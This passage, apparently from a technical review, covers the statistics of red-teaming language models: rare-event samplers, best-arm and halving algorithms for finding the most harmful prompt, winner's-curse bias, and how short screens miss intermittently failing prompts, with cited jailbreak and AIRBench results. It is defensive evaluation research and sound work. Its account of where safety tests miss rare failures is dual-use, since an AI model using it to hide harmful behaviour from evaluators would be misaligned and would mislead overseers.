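SCARCE also has a guarantee that holds even if the evaluator stops early. Let $\hat P$ be the running estimate at some level and $P$ the true probability of reaching that level. If no level's estimate is too high on average, the ratio $\hat P/P$ has a mean of at most 1 throughout the run. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to at most 5%. The estimate is therefore less than 20 times the true value with 95% confidence.

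In a safety test, underestimating the harm rate is the more worrying error, and the guarantee doesn't limit it. An estimate of $10^{-5}$ implies a true rate above $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but the true rate could still be $10^{-3}$. Wang and colleagues at one point call the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", but the inequality limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true rate. The rule of three, though weak, does give an upper limit on the harm rate.

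### A Markov chain without levels

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, use a Markov chain on whole texts in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They replace the hard levels with a gradual preference for high scores. The chain samples from the *tilted* distribution

$$P_\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda s(x)}\,P(x)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each move cuts the text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. For texts of equal length, the chain always accepts a version with a higher score and accepts a lower-scoring one with probability $e^{\lambda(s(x')-s(x))}$.

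This is a form of importance sampling in which the weight, $P(x)/P_\lambda(x)$, simplifies to $Z(\lambda)e^{-\lambda s(x)}$. The model's probabilities cancel out, so an evaluator needs only the finished texts and could use an online service, provided it can continue a partly written answer. The constants $Z(\lambda)$ are unknown, but Dorman and colleagues estimate them by running the chain at ten strengths in turn and comparing the overlapping results, a technique from computational chemistry.

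Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an eight-million-parameter model trained to write children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. They scored each text with a standard readability formula based on the lengths of words and sentences. With roughly 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chain estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than naive sampling could. Some of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave these a surprisingly high probability. They had no independent reference for the rarest scores, and doubling the length of the chains still changed some of those estimates by nearly 100%. They think these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

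Readability gives every text a different score. When a property is almost always absent, as harm usually is, they say the method needs a substitute that varies smoothly and correlates with the property. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token-presence events in ten-token GPT-2 texts, using the token's average log-probability as the substitute. They gave the chain 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method, Iterative Unalignment, counting the computation used to train it.

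| Target token | True probability | Dorman and colleagues' chain | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| "atten" | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| "iminary" | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| "sembly" | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| "soDeliveryDate" | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |

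For the three events rarer than about $10^{-5}$, the chain never produced the token in 128,000 texts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chain's local moves, which rarely find an isolated kind of text. They warn that chains can pass the usual convergence check and still miss the event.

The tilt may also have been too weak. It made "atten" only about six times as common as in ordinary text. With the same increase, "iminary" would appear about once in 128,000 texts, so finding none is unsurprising. Yang and colleagues used the same ten strengths for every token and didn't tune them. A stronger tilt might reach rarer events, but it would also make the chain reject more moves.

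## What does best-arm identification find, and what does it fail to measure?

An evaluator may want to find the most dangerous of 64 prompts before measuring any rate precisely. Statisticians call this kind of problem *best-arm identification*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by pulling its arm.

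In a harm test, each prompt is an arm and each rollout is a pull. The reward is 1 if the judge labels the rollout harmful and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward is the prompt's harm probability, and the "best" arm is the most harmful prompt. An arm can also be an attack strategy, in which case the evaluator applies it to a randomly drawn request at each pull. Red-teaming systems already choose among strategies adaptively, much as a bandit algorithm does. For example, *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that selects strategies for each model using judges' scores from earlier probing.

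### A different goal from counting or averaging

Most bandit research aims to maximise the reward collected during the experiment. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) contrasts two kinds of trial to show why this is sometimes the wrong aim. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, so successes during the trial matter. A cosmetics company testing formulas before a launch cares only about the formula it ends up selling. Red teaming is usually closer to the cosmetics trial, because a harmful rollout in the laboratory is valuable only as information.

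An algorithm that maximises successes keeps testing the prompt that currently seems most likely to elicit harmful behaviour, so it collects too little data on the others. The expected gap in success rate between its final choice and the true best arm shrinks only as a power of the budget. Algorithms designed for identification can make that gap shrink exponentially.

Estimating the overall harm rate requires yet another division of rollouts. Suppose one prompt fails 30% of the time and 63 others fail 5% of the time. The 63 milder prompts account for 91% of the harm, so Neyman allocation would give them most of the budget. A best-arm algorithm stops sampling them as soon as it can rule them out as the worst prompt.

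Best-arm problems also come in two versions. With a *fixed budget*, the evaluator has $n$ rollouts and tries to minimise the chance of naming the wrong arm. With *fixed confidence*, the evaluator sets a maximum chance of error, such as 5%, and samples until the algorithm can guarantee it. The fixed-budget version suits an evaluator with a set amount of computing time, but its answer need not come with a guarantee that it is good. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) calls this version "unverifiable" for that reason.

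Fixed-confidence theory usually assumes that one arm is strictly better than the rest. This assumption may not hold when harm is rare. If no prompt ever elicits harmful behaviour, all the arms are tied, and the algorithm may never meet its stopping condition.

### Eliminating arms in rounds

*Successive Rejects*, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, drops one arm at a time. With $K$ arms and $n$ rollouts, it works as follows:

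1. Give every remaining arm the same number of new rollouts, so that by the end of phase $k$ each has received
$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\overline{\log}(K)}\,\frac{n-K}{K+1-k}\right\rceil, \qquad \overline{\log}(K) = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i.$$
2. Drop the arm with the lowest average over all its rollouts, choosing at random if several tie.
3. Repeat until one arm is left, after $K-1$ phases.

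*Sequential Halving*, from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, drops half the arms at a time:

1. Divide the budget equally among $\log_2 K$ rounds, rounding up if necessary.
2. In each round, divide that round's rollouts equally among the remaining arms.
3. Keep the half with the highest averages and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until one arm is left.

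Because the number of arms halves each round, the number of new rollouts per arm doubles. The original version ranks arms only on the current round's rollouts. A common variant carries the earlier counts forward, as *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) does in its halving procedure.

How well these methods work depends on the gaps between arms. Number the arms from the highest true average $\mu_1$ to the lowest, and let $\Delta_i = \mu_1 - \mu_i$. The usual measure of hardness is

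$$H_2 = \max_{i \ge 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Telling arm $i$ apart from the best takes on the order of $1/\Delta_i^2$ rollouts on each. The factor $i$ appears because roughly that many arms are still sharing the budget when the comparison becomes critical. Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, give the error bound for Sequential Halving as

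$$P(\text{wrong arm}) \le 3R\,e^{-n/(8RH_2)}, \qquad \text{where } R = \log_2 K \text{ is the number of rounds.}$$

The error bound for Successive Rejects also falls exponentially with $n/(H_2 \log K)$, up to constants. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) proves that no fixed-budget algorithm can avoid the $\log K$ on every problem unless it knows the hardness beforehand. In that sense, Successive Rejects is optimal up to a constant. But the constant is in the exponent, where it can change the bound greatly, and the result concerns the hardest problems at large budgets. It is therefore little help in predicting performance on a particular set of prompts with a small budget.

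### Sixty-four prompts, one of which can fail

Suppose one of 64 prompts elicits harmful behaviour with probability 0.01, the other 63 never elicit it, and the evaluator has 7,680 rollouts. Sequential Halving runs six rounds of 1,280 rollouts, starting with 20 per prompt.

If the evaluator carries failure counts forward, a single failure is enough to keep the failing prompt from being eliminated, because every other prompt's count stays at zero. The algorithm can eliminate the failing prompt only while its count is also zero. All the remaining prompts are then tied, and random tie-breaking drops it with probability one half. To be eliminated in round $r$, the prompt must produce no failures in its $N_r$ rollouts so far, survive $r-1$ tie-breaks and lose the next, which happens with probability $0.99^{N_r}/2^r$.

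| Round | Prompts | New rollouts each | Total each, $N_r$ | Chance of no failure in $N_r$ | Chance of elimination in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 20 | 20 | 81.8% | 40.9% |
| 2 | 32 | 40 | 60 | 54.7% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 16 | 80 | 140 | 24.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 160 | 300 | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 320 | 620 | 0.2% | 0.006% |
| 6 | 2 | 640 | 1,260 | 0.0003% | under 0.00001% |

The last column adds up to 58%, which is the adaptive method's probability of missing the failing prompt. Equal allocation gives each prompt 120 rollouts and misses the failing one only if all 120 are clean, which has a probability of $0.99^{120}$, or 30%. Equal allocation therefore misses the prompt about half as often as the adaptive method.

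When halving loses the failure-prone prompt, it usually does so in the first round. Twenty rollouts of that prompt show a failure only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, all 64 prompts have identical scores, so halving discards half of them at random. Later rounds run enough rollouts to expose the prompt almost certainly, but it has often been discarded by then.

The original version of halving does even worse, eliminating the failing prompt 73% of the time. It ranks prompts on the current round alone, so it can discard a prompt that failed in round one but had no failures in round two. Successive Rejects, which starts with 29 rollouts per prompt and drops one prompt per phase, misses the failing prompt 49% of the time.

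No other schedule would beat equal allocation here. Until the first failure appears, every result is zero, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing which prompts to test more. It can only give some prompts more rollouts than others at random. Under halving, a prompt that never fails gets 20 rollouts half the time, 60 a quarter of the time and so on up to 1,260, and the average is still 120. This unequal allocation lowers the average chance of seeing a failure, because each extra rollout adds less than the one before. Increasing the rollouts from 120 to 1,260 raises the chance from 70% to nearly 100%, while reducing them to 20 lowers it to 18%.

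The theoretical bound is too loose to predict any of this. Every gap in the example is 0.01, so $H_2 = 64/0.0001 = 640{,}000$, and the bound on the probability of error comes to about 18, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 5% would take 181 million rollouts, but halving with carried-forward counts actually reaches 5% error with about 88,000, and equal allocation with about 19,000. The bound is so loose partly because it allows each outcome to vary as much as a fair coin toss, while outcomes with a 1% failure rate vary far less.

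### When halving wins

Suppose that one prompt fails 30% of the time, another 25%, and the other 62 never. Finding the two that can fail is easy, since 20 rollouts on either one will expose a failure more than 99% of the time, but it is hard to tell which of them fails more often.

Equal allocation spends 120 rollouts on each of the 62 harmless prompts and leaves only 120 for each contender. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard deviation of

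$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7 + 0.25\times0.75}{120}} = 0.058,$$

which is larger than the true difference of 0.05, so the evaluator names the wrong prompt about 19% of the time. Halving takes both contenders to the final, where each has 1,260 rollouts. The standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the chance of error to about 0.3%.

| Method | Misses a prompt at 1%, others at zero | Picks the wrong prompt, 30% against 25%, others at zero |
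|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 30% | 19% |
| Successive Rejects | 49% | 0.9% |
| Sequential Halving, counts carried forward | 58% | 0.3% |
| Sequential Halving, original | 73% | 2% |

The hardness measure predicts this contrast. Audibert and colleagues show that the budget needed under equal allocation grows with $K/\Delta_2^2$, where $\Delta_2$ is the smallest gap, as if every arm were as hard to rule out as the runner-up. In the example with two contenders, that figure is $64/0.05^2 = 25{,}600$, while $H_2$ is only 800, so elimination can greatly reduce the budget. In the example with a single failing prompt, both figures are 640,000, so elimination doesn't reduce it.

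Recent work on the schedule shows the same risk in a milder form. In *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, Khair and Komiyama (2026) kept the rules of Successive Rejects and optimised only its phase lengths. Their schedule shortens the early phases and lengthens the last ones. For arms with normally distributed rewards and equal variance, it achieves at least 11/12 of the best possible worst-case rate at which errors shrink, after adjusting for the difficulty of the problem. The original schedule's share falls to a quarter as the number of arms grows.

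In simulations, the new schedule had a lower error rate than the original on ten of 12 problems, and the difference was statistically clear on nine of them. On one problem, though, it was wrong 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the original. It had given each arm only 27 observations before the first elimination, compared with 53 under the original, and saved rollouts for a final round that the best arm often didn't reach. Unlike counts of rare harm, bell-curve rewards never tie, and even a single one carries some information. With 64 prompts and 7,680 rollouts, the new schedule would start with only 15 rollouts per prompt.

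Adapting to variance doesn't solve the problem either. Lalitha and colleagues modify halving so that, within each round, arms with noisier rewards get more pulls. When the variances are unknown, their algorithm first pulls each arm a minimum number of times, then allocates pulls using an upper limit on each variance, equal to the measured variance times a safety factor. A prompt with no failures has a measured variance of zero, so its upper limit is also zero whatever the safety factor. As with Neyman allocation after a clean pilot, the prompt gets no more pulls in that round once another prompt fails. The derivation assumes bell-curve noise, which practically never gives a measured variance of exactly zero.

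An algorithm that waits for evidence before dropping an arm looks more promising. In *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) propose *Continuous Rejects*, which can drop an arm after any rollout, depending on the observed gaps. They prove a better error guarantee for it than for Successive Rejects. An evaluator could also take a cruder lesson from the 64 prompts and sample them all equally until at least one fails, never dropping a prompt on a tie.

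Even when it works perfectly, a best-arm algorithm identifies only the prompt with the highest failure rate. If 40 of the 64 prompts can fail, halving keeps only 32 prompts after the first round, so it stops testing at least eight of those 40. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants a list of every prompt that can fail.

### Rare payoffs in advertising

One branch of the literature deals with rare events. In *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023) consider an advertiser choosing among advertisements that rarely lead to a sale. Perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks, and few who click buy anything.

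They work with fixed confidence and start from *Track-and-Stop*, an algorithm that repeatedly calculates the ideal division of samples from the results so far and steers towards it. Each calculation is slow. But when successes are rare, their number in a long series of trials nearly follows a *Poisson distribution*, which depends only on the expected number of successes. This simplifies the central quantity in the calculation, the average evidence that one trial gives for a true success rate $p$ over an alternative rate $q$. For rewards of a single size, it becomes

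$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + q - p.$$

With realistic probabilities and rewards, the simplified algorithm ran 6 to 12 times faster than the original and needed 1% to 13% more samples.

The approximation applies equally well to counts of harmful rollouts, but it saves computing time, not rollouts. Advertisers can run huge numbers of cheap trials, so the algorithm's own computing time can become the bottleneck. In a harm test, the rollouts are expensive and the algorithm's calculations cost almost nothing, so an evaluator would rarely accept 13% more rollouts for faster arithmetic. The method also still needs many rollouts when harm is rare. To tell a harm probability of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 0.00004 units of evidence per rollout. At that rate, it takes some 78,000 rollouts on one prompt for the data to favour the true rate by a factor of about 20.

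The setting also assumes that rare rewards are large, so that all the arms have comparable averages. An advertisement that sells a $2,000 product to one viewer in 10,000 earns 20 cents a view, while one that sells a $10 product to one viewer in 100 earns only 10 cents. But when every harmful rollout counts as 1, a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries always ranks below one that fails once in 100. The advertising model would fit better if the evaluator weighted failures by severity, so that one rare catastrophe could outweigh many minor lapses.

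### More prompts than rollouts

Sometimes the budget is too small for one rollout per prompt. In *Box Thirding*, Hwang and Park (2026) divide the errors that can then occur into two kinds. *Non-inclusion* means that no sufficiently good arm becomes a serious candidate, perhaps because the algorithm never tries one. *Misidentification* means that the candidates include a good arm but the algorithm picks a clearly worse one.

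Their algorithm draws arms in random order, samples each once and compares them three at a time. The arm with the highest average moves up a level and gets more samples, the lowest is out for good, and the middle one waits, without further samples, for a later comparison with other arms that are also waiting. A third of the arms at any level move up at once, a third of those that waited move up the next time, and so on. In total,

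$$\frac13 + \frac19 + \frac1{27} + \dots = \frac12,$$

so in the long run the method promotes half the arms at each level, as halving does. Unlike halving, it doesn't need to know the budget in advance, and the evaluator can stop it at any time and take the leading arm at the top level. On ratings from the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, the captions it chose came closer to the best caption's average score than those chosen by existing methods for small budgets.

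Zhao and colleagues propose another method for small budgets, *bracketing*, which runs halving on a small random subset of the arms, then on larger subsets while the budget lasts. Both methods are designed to find a near-best arm, which is a reasonable target when many arms are nearly as good as the best one, as with captions.

These methods are poorly suited to rare harm. A single person's rating of a caption is informative, but a single rollout from a prompt with a 1% harm probability is clean 99% of the time, so most three-way comparisons would be between three scores of zero. "Close to the best" can also become meaningless, because if the worst prompt fails 1% of the time, a prompt that never fails is within one percentage point of it.

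Suppose only one of 10,000 prompts can fail, it fails 1% of the time, and the evaluator has 5,000 rollouts. The prompt gets half a rollout on average, so the expected number of failures is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, and no allocation of the rollouts gives more than a 0.5% chance of seeing one. To do better, the evaluator needs more rollouts or outside information about which prompts are risky.

Hwang and Park also cite a proof that equal sampling is *admissible*, meaning that for any other algorithm, equal sampling does better on at least one problem. For example, it does better than halving on the 64 prompts with a single rare failure.

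### Why the winner's rate is too high

The winning prompt's observed rate after the search is usually higher than its true harm probability. Suppose all 64 prompts have a harm probability of exactly 1%, and each gets 120 rollouts. A typical prompt fails once or twice, but the prompt with the most failures has 4.4 on average, an observed rate of 3.6%. An evaluator who reported that rate would overstate the prompt's harm probability by more than a factor of three.

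The arm with the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to have both a high true rate and an estimate inflated by chance, an effect called the *winner's curse*. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that ordinary confidence intervals for the winner are invalid for the same reason.

The direct fix is to run the winning prompt again and estimate its rate only from the new rollouts. Because these rollouts were not used in the selection, their average is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's rate, whichever prompt won. In the example, the new estimate would average 1%.

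But fresh rollouts come out of the same budget. Setting aside 1,280 of the 7,680 rollouts leaves 100 per prompt to search for the single prompt that fails 1% of the time. This raises the chance of missing that prompt from 30% to 37%. If the search finds it, running it 1,280 more times will produce about 13 failures, enough to estimate its failure rate with a relative error of 28%.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied when such corrections are worth making in marketing experiments. When the treatments had similar effects, the least biased method was *cross-fitting*, which selects a winner on one part of the data, estimates its effect on another part, then swaps the parts and averages the estimates. When one treatment was far ahead, the uncorrected average did best, because luck hardly influenced which treatment won. For choosing the winner, as opposed to estimating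 its value, they recommend the uncorrected averages from all the data. An evaluator who can generate new rollouts can use every search result to choose the prompt and the new rollouts to measure it.

An estimate from fresh rollouts still applies only to the chosen prompt, which may not be the worst one. Berman and colleagues distinguish an estimate's error relative to the true value of the selected arm from its error relative to the true value of the arm that should have been selected. Fresh rollouts remove the bias in the first error but cannot reveal whether round one eliminated a more dangerous prompt.

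The results for the other prompts are biased too, usually in the opposite direction. Suppose a prompt with a harm probability of 10% gets ten rollouts. There is a 35% chance that none is harmful, in which case the evaluator drops the prompt and records a rate of zero. Otherwise, the evaluator runs 90 more rollouts and pools all 100, which gives 10.5% on average. Over both cases, the recorded rate averages 6.9%. As when pilot results are pooled with later ones, this bias arises because further rollouts partly correct an early overestimate, but a prompt dropped after an early zero gets no further rollouts.

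Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this downward bias is systematic when arms that look promising get more samples. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out its direction for Sequential Halving. In expectation, an arm's average is too high when that arm wins and too low when it loses. Over all runs, it is too low for every arm. An evaluator who averages the 64 observed rates from a halving search will therefore tend to underestimate the overall harm rate, even though the winner's rate tends to be too high.

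## How often does a quick screen discard prompts that later fail?

A *screen* is a first stage that uses few rollouts to decide which prompts receive more. Sequential Halving screens prompts in every round, and with 64 prompts it usually discarded the dangerous one in the first round. In *GAAPO*, Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy (2025) use halving to choose between wordings of an instruction, and warn that it can remove interesting candidates very early.

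The simplest screen runs $k$ rollouts of every prompt and drops the prompts that never fail. If a prompt's harm probability is $p$ per rollout, the screen drops it with probability $(1-p)^k$.

| Harm probability | Missed by 5 rollouts | Missed by 20 | Missed by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | almost never |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
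| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

A prompt that fails one time in ten passes a five-rollout screen more often than not. By the rule of three, catching 95% of prompts with harm probability $p$ takes about $3/p$ rollouts per prompt. Five rollouts catch 95% of prompts only if those prompts fail at least 45% of the time.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same from one rollout to the next. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known software flaws, and the repeated runs varied more than this assumption allows. Such variation can make clean screens more common. Suppose a prompt fails half the time on one day in five and never on other days, perhaps because the provider sometimes serves a different version of the model. Its average harm probability is 10%, but five rollouts on a randomly chosen day will all be clean 81% of the time, instead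 of the 59% the formula gives.

### Lost prompts and lost harm

An evaluator can measure a screen's losses by counting the failing prompts it drops or by adding up the harm those prompts would have caused. If $m$ prompts can fail, with harm probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the expected losses are

$$\text{share of failing prompts lost} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{share of harm lost} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^k}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

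The share of harm that the screen misses is never larger than the share of failing prompts it misses, because the share of harm gives more weight to prompts that fail often, which the screen usually catches. The two shares are equal only if all the failing prompts fail equally often.

The table shows the average results of screening two hypothetical sets of 10,000 prompts with 20 rollouts per prompt. In the concentrated set, ten prompts fail half the time and another 100 fail once in 1,000 rollouts. In the thinly spread set, 5,100 prompts fail once in 1,000 rollouts. The other prompts never fail. Running every prompt once gives an average of 5.1 harmful responses in either set, so the overall harm rate is the same.

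| | Concentrated | Thinly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that can fail | 110 | 5,100 |
| Failing prompts kept | 12 | 101 |
| Share of failing prompts lost | 89% | 98% |
| Share of harm lost | 2% | 98% |

An evaluator who measured the surviving prompts accurately and counted the discarded ones as safe would report nearly the true overall rate for the concentrated set, but a fiftieth of the true rate for the thinly spread set.

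In both sets, about 102 of the 200,000 screening rollouts are harmful, so the screen's raw results give the right rate. The error arises when the evaluator remeasures the prompts kept after screening, finds that most of them rarely fail, and records zero for the discarded prompts.

The raw results can also show how much harm the screen has lost. A prompt fails exactly once in $k$ rollouts with probability $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, and it produces $kp$ harmful rollouts on average. Adding these up over all prompts gives

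$$\text{share of harm lost} \approx \frac{\text{number of prompts that failed exactly once}}{\text{total number of harmful rollouts}}.$$

Strictly, this estimates the loss from a screen one rollout shorter. In the concentrated set, about two prompts fail exactly once, and dividing by the 102 harmful rollouts gives 2%. In the thinly spread set, about 100 prompts fail exactly once, which gives 98%.

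In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published the underlying method, which estimates the *missing mass*, the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing, where the chance that the next input triggers any new program behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the missing mass that stays valid even if evaluators use the results so far to decide when to stop testing.

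Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts and found that, for most models, the success probabilities had a heavy tail near zero, meaning that many prompts succeed very rarely. In the beta-binomial model, the share of prompts still unbroken after $k$ attempts falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this power law holds whenever the density of prompts near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. By the same calculation, the harm those prompts carry falls in proportion to $k^{-(b+1)}$. With $b = 0.4$, a screen with ten times as many attempts per prompt would miss 40% as many failing prompts and only 4% as much harm. Deepening a screen therefore improves an estimate of total harm much more than it improves a list of failing prompts.

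### Five rollouts against 150

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organised by risk categories from regulations and company policies. In three rollouts per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. More rollouts then revealed intermittent failures on many prompts that had looked safe.

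A larger study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), ran 5,694 AIRBench prompts on two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3n E4B. Each prompt received five rollouts as a screen and 150 new ones in a separate run, whether or not it had failed the screen. The study counted a prompt as a hidden failure if none of the five screening rollouts was harmful but at least one of the 150 was.

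| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, 5 rollouts per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Harmful responses, 150 rollouts per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed in the screen | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed in the long run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed the screen | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Further rollouts barely changed the rate of harmful responses, because they reduce the noise in that rate without shifting its expected value. But the number of failing prompts doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The quick screen had missed 51% of the prompts that eventually failed for Qwen and 74% for Gemma.

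The counts also give an upper bound on how much harm the screen lost. A prompt with harm probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^5$ to the expected loss, which is at most 0.067, when $p$ is one in six. For Qwen's 1,554 failing prompts, the expected loss is therefore at most about 104 of the 429 harmful responses in each pass through the benchmark. The screen lost half the failing prompts but, on average, no more than about a quarter of the harm. For Gemma, the upper bound is about half the harm. Prompts that never failed in the long run could add slightly to both figures, but the actual losses are probably well below these bounds, because few prompts will have had a harm probability of exactly one in six.

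Even 150 rollouts have only a 14% chance of catching a prompt that fails once in 1,000 rollouts. The study is most sensitive to prompts that fail 2% or 3% of the time, about 85% of which would show up as hidden failures. For Qwen, 4,133 prompts produced no harmful responses in 155 rollouts, but each could still have a harm probability of up to 1.9%. The judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of a sample of responses, and its errors could raise or lower the count of hidden failures.

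The study also used a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's answers less varied than at 1.0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, with five random seeds at each temperature. The judge's label (refusal, partial help or full help) changed between seeds on 15.4% of the requests at temperature 0.3 and on 22.8% at 1.0. A five-rollout screen would therefore probably miss more failures at the higher temperature.

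### Ranking the prompts that passed

Every prompt that passes the screen has zero failures, so the results give no basis for choosing which to retest first. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the prompts' wording could help. They converted each prompt into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and added 35 simple text measurements, such as length, readability and the presence of certain keywords. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from these features whether a screening rollout would be harmful.

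A prompt's own screening results never influenced its score. The team divided the prompts into five parts, keeping prompts with the same intent together, and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. The model therefore couldn't rank prompts well just by recognising reworded versions of requests that had already failed. The team did not use results from the long run in training.

The team counted the hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% of prompts that had passed the screen. For Qwen, 201 of these 493 prompts failed in the long run (40.8%), compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed. Those 201 made up 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures, whereas a random tenth would contain 10% on average. For Gemma, 40 of the 561 prompts in the top tenth failed, which was 18.7% of that model's hidden failures. An evaluator who followed up only the top tenth would miss about three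 quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's.

The next table compares the ranking with simpler rules. Each figure is the number of hidden failures in the top tenth divided by the number expected in a random tenth.

| Ranking rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed the screen | 2.31 | 1.82 |
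| Average similarity to the five closest prompts that failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| XGBoost, text measurements only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text measurements | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all features, including benchmark categories | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Looking up the most similar prompts that failed works nearly as well as the trained model and requires no training. But some rules work for one model and not another. The text measurements alone were almost as good as the full set for Qwen but almost useless for Gemma. Putting the longest prompts first helped with Gemma but was worse than chance for Qwen. Broadwater and Broadwater treat the comparisons between feature sets as exploratory, and didn't test the differences between methods for statistical significance.

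Choosing a tenth of the prompts at random is also a weak baseline. Following up Qwen's top tenth took $493 \times 150 = 73{,}950$ rollouts, enough to give every prompt that passed the screen another 15. If the number of failing prompts found grows with the logarithm of the number of rollouts between 5 and 150, those 15 would reveal about 320 hidden failures, compared with 201 from following up the top tenth. A beta distribution fitted to the screening results gives about 290. For Gemma, the same two calculations give about 84 and 50, compared with 40. These are rough interpolations, but they suggest that 150 rollouts per prompt was too many for a search. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once within 20 rollouts, and the evaluator can then stop and use the other 130 elsewhere. Running fewer rollouts per prompt on more of the highly ranked prompts would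 probably find more failures than either plan.

A smaller test used Qwen and the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, with and without a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. The long run extended the five screening rollouts to 25. Without that system prompt, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.9% in the screen to 6.2% in the long run, and the number of failing prompts rose from 36 to 57. The team also scored every response with StrongREJECT's rubric, counting any score above zero as a failure.

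| Safety prompt and judge | Hidden failures | Found in top tenth | Expected in a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With, safety judge | 2 of 309 | 1 | 0.2 |
| With, StrongREJECT rubric | 8 of 305 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Without, safety judge | 21 of 277 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Without, StrongREJECT rubric | 16 of 279 | 2 | 1.6 |

The ranking beat chance in all four cases, but by only about one prompt each time, and every confidence interval includes zero improvement. The small number of rollouts per request again limited what the test could find. Without the safety prompt, 18% of the requests had failed after 25 rollouts, compared with the 63.9% that Angell and colleagues found after 10,000. The teams used different judges and temperatures, which may explain part of the gap.

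### Failures that a ranking overlooks

A ranking trained on early failures can reflect only failures common enough to appear in the screen. Suppose 100 prompts on one topic each fail once in 1,000 rollouts. Five rollouts on each prompt will produce no failures 61% of the time, and the topic will then look completely safe in the training data. If the model also fails often on another topic, the ranking will favour that topic for follow-up.

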